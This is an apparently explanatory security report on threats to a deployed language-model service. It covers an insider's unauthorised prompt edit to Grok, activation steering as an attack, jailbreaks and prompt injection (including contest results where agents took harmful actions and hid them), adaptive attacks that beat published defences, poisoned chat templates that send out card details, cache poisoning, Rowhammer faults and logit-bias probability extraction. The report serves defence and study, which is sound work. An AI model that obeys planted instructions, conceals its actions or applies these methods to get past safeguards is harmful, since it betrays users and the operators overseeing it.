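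The hardware's owner has far more power. Anyone with administrative control of a machine can normally read its memory and replace its software, unless hardware protections such as encrypted memory prevent it. They could steer the model, but a rogue technician would probably gain more by copying customers' conversations. A government that can compel the host to cooperate might have a stronger reason to alter the answers secretly.

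Finally, someone might download the same 8-billion-parameter model at home and steer it away from refusing requests. The company would never see this person's requests and could do nothing about them.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

One case shows how an insider can change a deployed model's behaviour without retraining it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things, including baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2025).

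xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. According to the company's statement, which appears in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This was a prompt edit and not steering. xAI also admitted that somebody had got around its code review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The explanation is xAI's own, and the Associated Press story gives neither a name nor a motive for the employee involved.

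It was the second such episode in three months. In February, according to Fortune (2025), an employee had added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. A threat model that includes only hostile insiders would not cover this case.

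Users found the offending instruction in February by reading Grok's system prompt, but they discovered the May change through Grok's strange replies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok that day, told the Associated Press that it gave much the same answer whatever she asked. She suspected that someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear too often.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and add checks so that employees could not change them without review. These are sensible remedies for a prompt edit, but they would do little against an insider who used a steering vector. The published prompt would stay the same, and even if the vector were published too, few people could learn anything from reading a list of 4,096 numbers. A review process for prompts might not cover the vector file either.

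### Does access to the weights make steering redundant?

The main objection to treating steering as a separate threat is that anyone who can change a model's hidden states can usually change its weights too. They could fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests and save the result, so they would never need to steer it. On this view, steering is just one of several things an attacker can do after the important security failure has happened.

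Verma and colleagues argue that steering changes only the forward pass, while fine-tuning also needs the backward pass. They consider inference-time attacks much easier to implement than fine-tuning and say they take less compute. They also point out that the attacker doesn't need to hide a suspicious prompt, although this is also true of an attacker who has fine-tuned the model.

The cost argument is weak because removing safety training takes very little fine-tuning. Verma and colleagues' own review cites Qi and colleagues, who compromised the safeguards of several models with between 10 and 100 harmful training examples. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running the model. An attacker who makes five passes through 100 examples of 500 tokens each would train on 250,000 tokens, which takes about as much computation as running the model on 750,000. If the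 example service's 10,000 daily requests average 1,000 tokens each, it processes 10 million tokens a day. The attacker's training would therefore take about 7.5% of the service's daily computation, or less than two hours of its average load.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. A common way of fine-tuning every parameter needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for this model, compared with 16 gigabytes to store the weights for normal use. But low-rank adaptation, which trains only an adapter, avoids most of this extra memory use. Verma and colleagues report that Lermen and colleagues used it to reduce refusals by several Llama models to below 1% on two sets of harmful requests.

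The distinction between forward and backward passes has another problem. Some weight edits need no backward pass at all. Suppose part of a layer takes an input x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a fixed list of numbers b, and the model adds the result to the hidden state. Steering with a vector v at strength α then gives

(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv).

Someone with the weights can make a steering vector permanent by replacing a bias b with b + αv, where v is the vector and α is its strength. Many models have no bias at this point, so the attacker has to add one. The method works only if v and α stay the same for every token. Within those limits, the edited model produces the same answers as the steered one and uses almost the same amount of compute.

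The objection therefore holds for someone who controls their own copy of the model and wants it to answer harmful requests. Steering is convenient for that person but adds little to what they can already do. If a threat model already includes people who fine-tune the downloaded model for this purpose, listing steering as an additional danger of the same size would count most of the harm twice.

It fails for the publisher of a vector, who has no access to the company's weights. Fine-tuning a private copy of the model would not affect the company's customers, but the vector reaches the company's own model. The publisher could have uploaded a malicious adapter or a complete model instead, but the company would be more likely to test those.

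The objection also fails for an insider who wants to avoid detection, because steering leaves the weight file unchanged and a checksum on it would still pass. At the example service, this would matter most if one team guarded the weights and another could change the serving settings. An insider who could also disable the checksum would have less need for steering, but switching on a vector for one customer and removing it an hour later is still easier than doing the same with a second set of weights.

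A hosted service that exposes steering but not weights is the clearest exception, because its customers cannot edit the weights instead. A service like Ember added limited danger because anyone could download the same Llama models, though running the 70-billion-parameter one takes expensive hardware. The danger would be much greater if a provider offered unrestricted steering of a closed model, because customers could then weaken the refusals of a model they could not download and modify themselves.

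## Attacks that enter through text

Most people who attack a language model can only supply text. They type it into the chat box or leave it in a web page, file or email for the model to read.

### Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection

Anyone with an account can attempt a jailbreak or a direct prompt injection, because both enter through the user's message. A jailbreak targets the limits the model learned in safety training, while a direct prompt injection targets the developer's instructions. A customer of the example service might use an injection to make the writing assistant reveal its system prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that users can recover the system prompt and to keep secrets out of it.

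Jailbreaks work partly because training gives a model objectives that can conflict. The model learns to follow instructions, to continue a text consistently and to refuse harmful requests. If an attacker presents a harmful request as a scene in a story, following the instruction and keeping to the story both favour answering, and together they can outweigh the tendency to refuse.

Text attacks also succeed because safety training covers some inputs poorly, such as rare languages and unusual encodings. More varied safety examples can narrow these gaps. They do less to resolve the conflict between following instructions and staying safe, since a model that stopped following instructions would be useless.

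Direct injection works because the developer's instructions and the user's message share one channel. Training can teach the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, but nothing in the computation enforces that priority.

Attackers can also spread a request over several messages. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models this way, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with single messages and 8% to 88% of the time in conversations. The rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. A conversation gives the attacker more chances, so repetition may explain part of the increase, but three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single messages. The ranking of the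 models also changed between the two tests, so a company that chooses a model by its single-message score could easily choose badly.

If the model can call tools, any of these attacks can cause it to take actions as well as produce text. This matters most when the model has permissions that the user lacks, such as access to other customers' records.

### Indirect prompt injection

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which users work against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which a third party works against the user. In an indirect injection, the attacker only needs to leave text where the model will later read it, and does not need an account with the service.

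An attacker can plant text in a collection of documents that the system searches. Xu and Parhi describe one such attack, called PoisonedRAG. For it to succeed, the search software must fetch the attacker's passage when someone asks the targeted question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. If the assistant searches the open web, the attacker may only need to publish a page. A convincing false statement can work without any instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden commands could miss the passage.

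Xu and Parhi also describe a defence, TrustRAG, which groups documents by similarity to filter out suspicious ones and then uses the model's own knowledge to resolve contradictions. The second step is probably weakest on recent events, which are the reason the example service fetches web pages.

Attackers can also insert instructions through tool results. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to send out a company's recent internal messages. Anthropic considers the danger greatest when a model can both read private data and act for the user.

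OpenAI tested this kind of risk on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trains to find weaknesses in other models. It practised in a simulation and then attacked the real agent, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The agent cut the price of one item to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order.

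An injection can outlast the page that carried it if the agent saves the planted instruction to its long-term memory. The attacker needs no additional access for this. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list contamination between users, which could occur if an application lets several users' sessions share the same memory.

#### A public contest

Gray Swan, a security company, ran an indirect prompt injection contest with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each contestant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a file, and had to use it to make an agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal the action. In one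 scenario, contestants had to make an assistant that was checking for urgent emails mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the most resistant model failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Across all models, agents that called ordinary tools were more vulnerable (4.8%) than those that operated a graphical screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

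Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the scoring lowered the rates, because an attack counted only if the agent's reply also met certain requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those met the requirements for the reply. A company worried about deleted files would care about the 16%. The contest gave each agent only one turn, so its results don't cover instructions that an agent saves to memory and retrieves later.

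Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One group of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one company's model and use it on another's, without making hundreds of suspicious attempts on the target.

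### Optimised adversarial text

Attackers can also use software to write the text. In a well-known method, the attacker adds a short string of tokens to a harmful request and chooses an opening for the answer that signals agreement, because a model that begins its answer this way will often go on to fulfil the request. A program estimates which replacements in the string would make that opening more probable, tries them, keeps the best and repeats.

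The program makes its estimates from gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, so the attacker must run it on a model whose weights they have. They can then enter the finished string through an ordinary text box, including on other models, since *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) notes that such strings can transfer. Nasr and colleagues put one standard version of the search at 256,000 trial queries for a string of 20 tokens, and they still consider gradient-based attacks unreliable.

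The plain version is also easy to detect, because it produces improbable text and unusual hidden states. But an attacker who knows the detector can add a penalty for suspicious text, so that the program searches for text that both works and evades detection. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), existing detectors caught almost none of these attacks.

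Attacks that enter through text can also evade defences that monitor hidden states instead of words. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites earlier work in which optimised strings evaded detectors that use a model's activations to identify when it has drifted from its task. Researchers later adapted this kind of optimisation to steering by altering the example texts used to compute a steering vector.

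### When attackers adapt to the defence

Testing a defence only against a fixed list of known attacks can make it look far better than it is. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and chose an attack to suit each one. They used gradients, a language model that learned from its successful attacks, and an evolutionary search in which a model proposed variations. They also held a contest with more than 500 people. The table gives their main results from automated attacks.

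| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
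| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

With fixed attacks, the rates had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues had similarly got past all eight indirect-injection defences they tested, each more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

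These figures are not estimates of how often a real attack would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a large computing budget, and their search against the filters received the detector's confidence score after each try. A company would not normally show its users that score. Hiding it is only a modest obstacle, though, because the human contestants found successful attacks in every case with limited feedback. On one subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

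### What the defences can do

Training on a fixed set of attacks did badly in those tests, but Nasr and colleagues expected better results from training in which the attacks improve with the model. OpenAI does this by rewarding GPT-Red for causing failures and the defending models for resisting while still finishing their original tasks.

One of GPT-Red's methods was to plant text that imitated the target's own reasoning notes. Help Net Security reports that this method fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and now fools GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) says that OpenAI's researchers had not seen the method before. However, it was the most successful of 27 strategies in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues had described four months earlier.

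GPT-5.6 Sol's measured resistance depends heavily on the test. It fails on 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, but it was trained against that attacker. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a failure rate of about 3.8% on a set of stronger injections. Anthropic, a competitor, measured failure rates of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts on a newer set of Gray Swan attacks.

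On that set, Anthropic reports 0.2% and 2.0% for its own Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards. These results are much better than most rivals', but the test used 1,130 existing attacks that had worked on several models, not attacks adapted to Opus 5. Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed sets can give false confidence.

Repeated attempts remain a problem. In an earlier Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The lower figures suggest that the model resisted consistently in some scenarios and was weak in others. Limiting how many messages one account can send would slow a jailbreaker, but an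 attacker who plants instructions in a web page gets another attempt each time a new user's assistant reads it.

#### Filters

Filters on inputs and actions can reduce these rates further. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 7.03% per attempt without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

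By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting no successful prompt injections against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are treated as independent trials, this result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

Anthropic's products check tool results before the model acts on them, and some also use a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several detectors didn't stop their attacks. A check on the action may be harder to fool than another check on the text, since the attacker can rephrase an instruction to delete a file but still needs the file deleted.

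Filters also block legitimate requests. Suppose a filter at the example service catches 90% of the day's 50 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 9,950. It would block 45 harmful requests and about 100 legitimate ones. Harmless messages that sound dangerous increase these errors, and a stricter filter would block more of them.

#### Separation and least privilege

Developers often try to separate instructions from data by putting markers around outside text and telling the model to ignore any commands between them. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) explains that an attacker who knows the format can imitate the closing marker, so that the rest of the planted text appears to come from the developer. Dziemian and colleagues recommend a stronger separation, in which the surrounding software keeps untrusted text from controlling what the agent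 does next. Their contest compared models, so it did not measure how well such designs work.

Developers can also limit the damage from a successful injection by applying least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The example service's assistant needs to fetch web pages, but not to send emails or read billing records.

The email scenario shows the limits of this defence. The attack used only the permission to mark messages as read, which an assistant that manages an inbox may need. Asking the user to approve each action would help if the user read the requests carefully, but that is unlikely when there are dozens a day. Approval requests are worth the interruption for irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions.

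### Evidence left behind

A text attack leaves evidence that an investigator can read, because the planted instruction or false statement was in the sequence that the model processed. A company can recover this text if it saves the complete sequence, including retrieved pages, tool results and stored memory, and not just the user's message. The attack may be hard to recognise, since some texts that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like ordinary office policy. But the company can remove a suspicious passage and run the model again to see whether the behaviour changes.

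Steering leaves the prompt unchanged. If the poisoned vector makes the example service's assistant answer a harmful request, the log will contain only an ordinary request and a bad answer, with no sign of the cause. To distinguish steering from a text attack, the company would have to run the saved sequence on a clean copy of the model, with the same sampling options and no vector. A text attack should often still work on the clean copy, but the vector's effect should disappear.

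One run on the clean copy isn't enough to tell whether the text caused the behaviour, because sampling varies. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many did not. An attack that works half the time would fail five times in a row about 3% of the time. If the clean copy refuses the text in all of five or more runs, the company should look for a cause outside the prompt.

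## Attacks on decoding, caches, hardware and serving software

If a clean copy of the model refuses a request that the company's copy answered, steering is only one possible cause. An attacker can also change the answer by tampering with the chat template, the cache, the machine's memory or the serving software, without changing the user's message or the weight file. Some of these components also leak information about other people's conversations.

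The table follows a request through the system. Its last column gives the closest heading in the catalogue by Verma and colleagues.

| Target | What the attacker does | Access needed | Objective harmed | Closest heading in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Adds hidden instructions | Publishes a model file that the company downloads | Integrity, confidentiality | None |
| Tokeniser | Changes how text becomes tokens | Supplies or edits the tokeniser file | Integrity | Inference-time attacks |
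| Cached state | Plants, reads or overwrites stored results | Anything from an ordinary account to control of the server | Integrity, privacy | None |
| Memory | Flips stored bits | Runs a program on the same machine | Integrity, privacy | None |
| Batching | Crowds out other users' tokens | Has an account whose requests share a batch with theirs | Integrity | Side-channel attacks |
| Sampling options | Weakens refusals or works out token probabilities | Holds a developer's API key | Integrity, confidentiality | Inversion and side-channel attacks |
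| Network traffic | Measures encrypted packets | Can watch the connection | Privacy | None |
| Compute budget | Makes requests expensive to answer | Has an account or a web page | Availability | None, although it appears among attackers' goals |

Some of the gaps are deliberate, since Verma and colleagues exclude ordinary cybersecurity exploits. The catalogue also dates from 2024, before most of the research on templates and caches. Other surveys cover attacks on the compute budget better. Xu and Parhi list denial of service in their third phase, and De Maio and colleagues discuss it at length. A bad template or tokeniser fits naturally in Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's packaging stage, but a team would have to think to look for one.

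### Chat templates and tokenisers

The altered template tested by Fogel and colleagues puts hidden instructions at the start of the prompt, before the developer's. Models are trained to give instructions in that position the most authority, so the attack exploits the model's obedience without having to confuse it. Models that followed instructions more faithfully were also easier to exploit, although the experiments don't show that one caused the other.

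The attack is most dangerous in agents. Fogel and colleagues tested a shopping agent whose model had a poisoned template, triggered by wording found on ordinary checkout pages. In all four runs that reached a checkout, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to a server standing in for the attacker's, then completed the purchase as usual. The server received nothing in three runs that never reached a checkout.

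Fogel and colleagues also ran the attack on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. With the trigger present, two models carried out the attacker's action in 61% and 69% of runs, while a third, Qwen3-8B, did so in only 19%. They attribute the lower rate to Qwen3-8B's long reasoning, which sometimes used up its token allowance, and not to refusal. But in other failed attacks the model kept to the user's task, which a customer would reasonably count as resistance.

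Defences against prompt injection did little, because they look for bad instructions in messages and retrieved text. Marking outside text as untrusted made no measurable difference on AgentDojo. On another set of tasks, a defensive instruction cut the success rate of attacks on one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

The poisoned files also passed the automated security scans at Hugging Face, the largest public hub for open-weight models. Those scans look for malware and unsafe code, and a template that adds a sentence to a prompt contains neither. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar backdoor that was also made without retraining.

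A company can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues warn that this raises many false alarms, because companies often edit templates for good reasons. They suggest that hubs instead scan for templates that test the user's words and then add instructions. An attacker who expects the scan can disguise this pattern by encoding the trigger.

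For a single company, it is simpler to review one template, store it separately and have the serving software load that copy instead of the one that comes with the model. The company should also log the complete prompt after the template has run, so that the log includes any instructions the template added.

The tokeniser often arrives in the same downloaded file. Someone who alters it can make the model receive the wrong tokens for the user's text. Checking for an exact match with the developer's version works better here, because companies have less reason to edit a tokeniser.

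### Cached state

The key-value cache holds two lists of numbers for each earlier token at each layer. The key helps determine how much attention a later token pays to that earlier token, and the value is the information it takes from it. For a new token with query q, the attention step computes

softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V,

where K and V contain the cached keys and values and d is the length of a key. If somebody changes K or V, the model behaves as though it had read something different.

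In ordinary prefix reuse, two requests share cached results only up to the first token where they differ. The model would have computed the same results without sharing, so an attacker can't use it to plant a false result without some other flaw.

A newer method, position-independent reuse, also shares results when the same passage appears in the middle of two different prompts. This saves more work but relies on the false assumption that a passage's keys and values don't depend on the text before it. *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker sends the service a popular document with a specially designed string in front of it, and the string alters the results that the server stores for the document. When another customer asks about the same document, the server reuses those results and the model gives the answer the attacker chose,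 even though the string isn't in the customer's prompt.

At the example service, the document could be a web page that the assistant fetches often. The attacker would need only an ordinary account, but the attack would fail unless the service used position-independent reuse and shared its cache between customers.

Zhang and colleagues designed the strings on their own copy of the model, using the same gradient search that produces optimised adversarial text. On four sets of questions, a single attempt changed the model's answer in about 94% of cases on average and produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in about 90%. In one comparison, a 32-token optimised string always worked, a random string of the same length never did, and a plain instruction to give the wrong answer worked 17.5% of the time.

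These figures assume that the attacker has the same model as the service. When Zhang and colleagues designed strings on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used them against a 70-billion-parameter one, the attacker's chosen answer appeared about 37% of the time. The answer changed in some way about 75% of the time, but the 37% is the better guide to what an attacker could control. Even without an attacker, position-independent reuse lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73% to 58% on one set of questions.

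To recover that accuracy, some systems recompute part of the cached material, usually 10% to 20%. This also weakens the attack, but even with half of the material recomputed, it still succeeded 31% to 49% of the time, depending on how the system chose which tokens to recompute. Recomputing 80% reduced the success rate to between 11.5% and 13%, but the overhead was about 3.5 times that of recomputing 20%, which removes most of the benefit of sharing the cache. A company whose customers don't trust one another should either limit sharing to prefix reuse or keep a separate cache for each customer.

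Prefix reuse can leak one user's prompt to another. A request returns faster when its opening text is already cached, so an attacker can guess the start of another user's prompt and check the guess by timing the reply. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) cites three studies that recovered prompts this way. Separate caches also prevent this. One way to separate them is to mix a secret value for each customer into the cache lookup, so that identical text from two customers never matches.

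Other attacks require access to the server. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to reconstruct a user's input from a stolen cache, one of which adds an instruction to repeat the previous content. Stored caches therefore need to be protected as carefully as conversation logs. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) replaced part of a live cache with values computed from text on a different topic. Across 324 configurations on the Qwen 3 models, the conversation changed topic only when they overwrote every layer. An attacker who can do this can write to the model's internal state as it runs, and could probably use activation steering too.

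The test for steering at the end of the last section can't distinguish a steering vector from a poisoned cache. A clean copy of the model starts with an empty cache, so its answers would return to normal in either case. To tell them apart, the company can empty the cache on the original server and run the request again. If the bad answer persists, the cache wasn't the cause.

### Bit flips and shared hardware

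Computer memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory so many times that bits in a neighbouring row change. The program doesn't need permission to read or write the neighbouring row, but it has to run on the same machine, so someone who can only send prompts can't carry out the attack.

*BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier attacks that used real Rowhammer faults to change a model's weights. PrisonBreak targeted graphics processor (GPU) memory and made safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. TFL targeted ordinary memory and pushed the model's responses to selected prompts towards an attacker's answers. A checksum on the weight file would miss both attacks, so the company would have to check the copy in memory.

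Wang and colleagues instead attacked the table that records which cache blocks belong to which request. Serving software such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program, divides the cache into numbered blocks, typically of 16 tokens. If one number in the table changes, the model reads somebody else's block. In binary, 5 is 101 and 7 is 111, so a single flipped bit can send a request from block 5 to block 7. The attacker can send extra requests to influence which blocks the server assigns, until flipping a bit known to be vulnerable would lead to the victim's block.

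This fault can reveal one customer's information to another. In the paper's example, the victim asks about treatment for stage 2 lung cancer and the attacker asks about flu. After the fault, the model's reply to the attacker discusses the cancer. Wang and colleagues simulated such faults in seven models and got a disclosure from each.

The same fault can change the victim's answer. Researchers simulated it in 248 medical scenarios by replacing the cached description of a patient's symptoms with a milder one. They counted the attack as successful when the model recommended less urgent care and its reply still seemed to fit the patient's question. This happened in 5.2% to 41.1% of cases, depending on the model and the judge.

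Much of that range comes from disagreement among the five language models used as judges. Their estimates of the rate for one small Llama model ranged from 5.2% to 31.9% on the same answers. Wang and colleagues had checked that the judges could spot a reply written for a patient with a different complaint. But the experiment needed them to spot replies that address the right complaint and understate its severity, which is harder. The results show that the attack can make medical advice less urgent, but they don't reliably show how often it does.

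They also tried real Rowhammer faults on a desktop processor with memory known to be vulnerable. The disclosure attack worked in 3 of 10 campaigns and the attack on answers in 8 of 10, with a 90-minute limit per campaign. The researchers used privileged software to put the table in a vulnerable part of memory, and they paused the model while they attacked. Without that software, they managed to place the table there in 36 of 302 attempts. On a busy server, an attacker can't reliably predict the block numbers, so the fault might expose a random customer or do nothing useful.

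For now, this attack is a credible threat mainly to services that run on machines shared with strangers. The researchers didn't carry out the whole attack on a GPU, where most large models run. But other researchers have flipped bits in GPU memory, including on a GPU with error correction, so error correction reduces the risk without removing it.

The more direct defence is for the serving software to keep a second record of which blocks it assigned and check each table entry against it before use. After Wang and colleagues contacted them in September 2026, the developers of vLLM and of Sonar, a related program, wrote patches that do this. The patches blocked every corruption the researchers tested, but they slowed the software. The example service could also rent a whole machine to keep strangers' programs off it.

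Customers can also interfere with one another without a hardware fault, as in the 2024 attack by Hayes and colleagues on mixture-of-experts models. Removing the limit on how many tokens each expert accepts, or batching each customer's requests separately, would prevent it. Deliberate switching of experts by an operator to change the model's behaviour is closer to steering.

### Sampling options

In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could jailbreak models by changing the settings that control how the software picks tokens, without rewriting the request. Their work is now mainly of historical interest, but Chouldechova and colleagues also drew harmful answers from an unmodified Llama 2 model by sampling repeatedly at a high temperature. A company that lets developers choose these settings should test refusals repeatedly across the whole range it offers.

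Some services offer a logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to a token's score before the software picks the next token. Developers can use it to keep an unwanted word out of product descriptions, but they could also use it to suppress the words that usually begin a refusal.

A less obvious problem is that this option can reveal probabilities the service never displays. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the leading token has score z₁ and another token has score zᵢ. If the attacker adds a bias to the other token, it wins once the bias exceeds

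bᵢ = z₁ − zᵢ.

The smallest bias that makes it win is therefore the gap between the two scores. The attacker can find it by trying a value, seeing which token comes out and narrowing the range by half each time. The gaps are enough to calculate every probability, because adding the same amount to all the scores would leave the probabilities unchanged:

pᵢ = e^(−bᵢ) / Σ e^(−bⱼ),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary and the leader's own gap is zero. If there were only three possible tokens, with gaps of 0, 0.69 and 1.79, their probabilities would be 60%, 30% and 10%.

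Measuring a gap that lies between 0 and 20 to within 0.01 this way takes 11 requests. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the attacker would need about 1.4 million requests to recover the probabilities at a single position, or about 140 days of the example service's normal traffic. A limit on requests would stop that, but it wouldn't stop someone who cares about only a few tokens. Verma and colleagues also note that Finlayson and colleagues later found a more efficient method.

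A model's output probabilities are useful to an attacker because they contain information about the text that produced them. Morris and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct hidden prompts from these probabilities, and larger target models were no harder to attack. With enough of this output, an attacker can also recover the weights of the model's last layer. Both attacks harm confidentiality. The probabilities can also help an attacker optimise adversarial text.

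A provider can remove the bias option, cap the size of the bias or allow it only for a short list of approved tokens. With a cap, an attacker can still measure gaps smaller than the cap, which belong to the most likely tokens. The example service has little reason to offer the option, since a developer who wants to avoid a word can usually say so in the prompt. Removing it wouldn't end prompt theft, because Morris and colleagues also worked on reconstructing prompts from the text output alone.

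### Network traffic and the compute budget

Encryption hides the words in a reply but not necessarily their lengths. If a service sends each token as soon as the model produces it, someone watching the connection can estimate the token's length from the packet's size. Weiss and colleagues, as described by Wang and colleagues, trained language models to reconstruct replies from these lengths. The watcher could be whoever runs the customer's wireless network, and needs no account with the service. The service can pad packets to a fixed size or send several tokens together, which makes the text appear slightly less smoothly.

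In an attack on the compute budget, the attacker uses the service as intended but runs up the company's bill. Modern models often write out long reasoning before they answer, so a request that makes them reason for much longer than usual can cost far more to serve. If an attacker got 100 of the example service's daily requests to use 30,000 tokens each instead of the usual 1,000, the day's total token use would rise by 29%.

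Per-account limits work against a user who sends such requests directly, but they work badly if the attacker hides a long puzzle in a web page, because the requests then come from ordinary customers and use up their allowances. The company therefore also needs a per-request limit that counts both the reasoning notes and the visible answer. If that limit is too low, the assistant will fail on difficult questions that customers want answered.

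## Steering by someone who controls the running model

An insider or the hardware's owner could steer the example service's model without changing the prompt, the cache or the weight file. But researchers run most steering experiments on open-weight models that they fully control, so their position is closer to that of someone who has downloaded the model and could fine-tune it instead. The results show what steering can do without any defences in place.

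### From contrasting texts to a changed answer

To make a steering vector, a person collects two sets of texts that differ in one behaviour, such as requests that a model answers and requests that it refuses. They run each text through the model, record the hidden state at a chosen layer, average each set and subtract one average from the other. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, write x⁺ for texts that show the wanted behaviour and x⁻ for texts that don't. The steering vector is then

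v = mean of h(x⁺) − mean of h(x⁻),

where h(x) is the hidden state for text x. While the model is running, the software replaces the hidden state h at that layer with

h + αv,

where α is the strength. The remaining layers then compute the answer from the changed state.

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers instead of thousands. The first represents refusal, the second represents formatting, and the model refuses whenever the first is positive. Two requests that it answers have the states (−0.7, 1) and (−0.3, 0), with an average of (−0.5, 0.5). Two requests that it refuses have the states (0.4, 0) and (0.6, 1), with an average of (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the refused average from the answered average gives v = (−1, 0). The formatting numbers cancel because both pairs contain the same mix of formatting.

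A new harmful request produces the state (1, 1), so the model refuses. Adding three times the vector gives

(1, 1) + 3 × (−1, 0) = (−2, 1).

The first number is now negative, so the model answers, and its formatting stays the same.

This clean result depends on well-matched texts. If both refused requests had a formatting value of 1 and both answered requests had 0, the vector would be (−1, −1), and adding three times that vector would change the formatting as well. In a real model, refusal also corresponds to a direction across thousands of numbers rather than to a single number. Aidakhmetov and colleagues point out that this direction is not guaranteed to be at a right angle to the one for, say, bullet points, so a vector for one behaviour can affect another.

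### Where the method came from

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced a version that needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They tested a vector for weddings on GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they added the vector at the best layer, more than 90% of the generated texts contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

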